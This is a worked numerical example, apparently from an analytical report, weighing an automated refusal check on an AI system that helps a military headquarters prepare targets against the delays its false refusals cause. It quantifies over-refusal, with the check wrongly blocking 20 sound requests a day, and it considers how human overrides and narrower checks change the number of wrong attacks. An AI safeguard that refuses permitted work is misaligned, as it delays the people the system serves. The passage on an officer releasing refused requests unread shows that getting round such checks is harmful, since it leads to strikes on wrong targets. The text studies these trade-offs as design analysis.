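The numbers in this example are invented. A headquarters uses an AI system to help prepare targets. Each day its staff submit 1,000 sound requests and ten flawed ones. A flawed request might list a building that is now a clinic. An automated check refuses requests that seem to break the rules. It stops nine of the ten flawed requests but also refuses 2 percent of the sound ones, or 20 a day.

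When the check refuses a sound request, an analyst spends five minutes reviewing it and another 15 reaching a senior officer who can override the refusal. With 20 such refusals a day, the total delay is 20 × (5 + 15) = 400 minutes a day. Human reviewers later catch eight in ten of the flawed targets that get past the check.

The commander could keep the check, remove it or redesign it. One redesign keeps an officer with override authority on duty at all times, which cuts the time an override takes from 15 minutes to one. A second keeps the officer and also narrows the check so that it refuses only 0.5 percent of sound requests, but it then stops eight flawed requests instead of nine.

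| Option | False refusals a day | Delay for each | Total delay a day | Flawed requests past the check | Wrong attacks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the check as it is | 20 | 20 minutes | 400 minutes | 1 | 0.2 |
| Remove the check | 0 | None | None | 10 | 2 |
| Faster override | 20 | 6 minutes | 120 minutes | 1 | 0.2 |
| Faster override and narrower check | 5 | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 | 0.4 |

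Removing the check saves 400 minutes a day but causes 54 more wrong attacks in a 30-day month. The faster override saves 280 of those minutes without causing any additional wrong attacks, though the headquarters has to staff the post around the clock. Narrowing the check saves another 90 minutes a day but causes six more wrong attacks a month, which seems like a bad trade for most missions.

The average delay of 24 seconds per request is misleading, because 20 of the 1,000 requests lose 20 minutes each and the other 980 lose almost no time. Removing the check prevents those 20 delays a day but adds 1.8 wrong attacks, so removing it is worthwhile only if each delay does at least 9 percent as much harm as a wrong attack. A 20-minute delay does almost no harm to a raid planned for tomorrow, but even six minutes could be too long for soldiers under fire.

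Suppose 50 of the sound requests are that urgent. At the ordinary rate, the check wrongly refuses one of them a day. If its mistakes cluster in high-stakes cases, as *ARMOR 2025* suggests refusals tend to, it might refuse five. The commander could exempt only the urgent requests. If 5 percent of the flawed requests are urgent too, the exemption would cause about three more wrong attacks a month instead of 54. By ARI's argument, the true number would be higher, because hurried requests probably contain more errors.

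With the faster override, the duty officer may start to release refused requests without reading them, because 20 of the 29 requests the check refuses each day are sound. The table leaves out this danger. If the officer released three of the nine flawed requests, wrong attacks would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 a day. The narrower check refuses only 13 requests a day, and eight of them are flawed, so the officer has more reason to read each one. The narrower check might therefore be safer in practice, and the headquarters could find out by recording what the officer releases.

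The table also assumes that later reviewers are as likely to catch the mistakes the check misses as any others. If the reviewers and the check rely on the same outdated map, both will miss the clinic, and a new map would help more than any change to the check.
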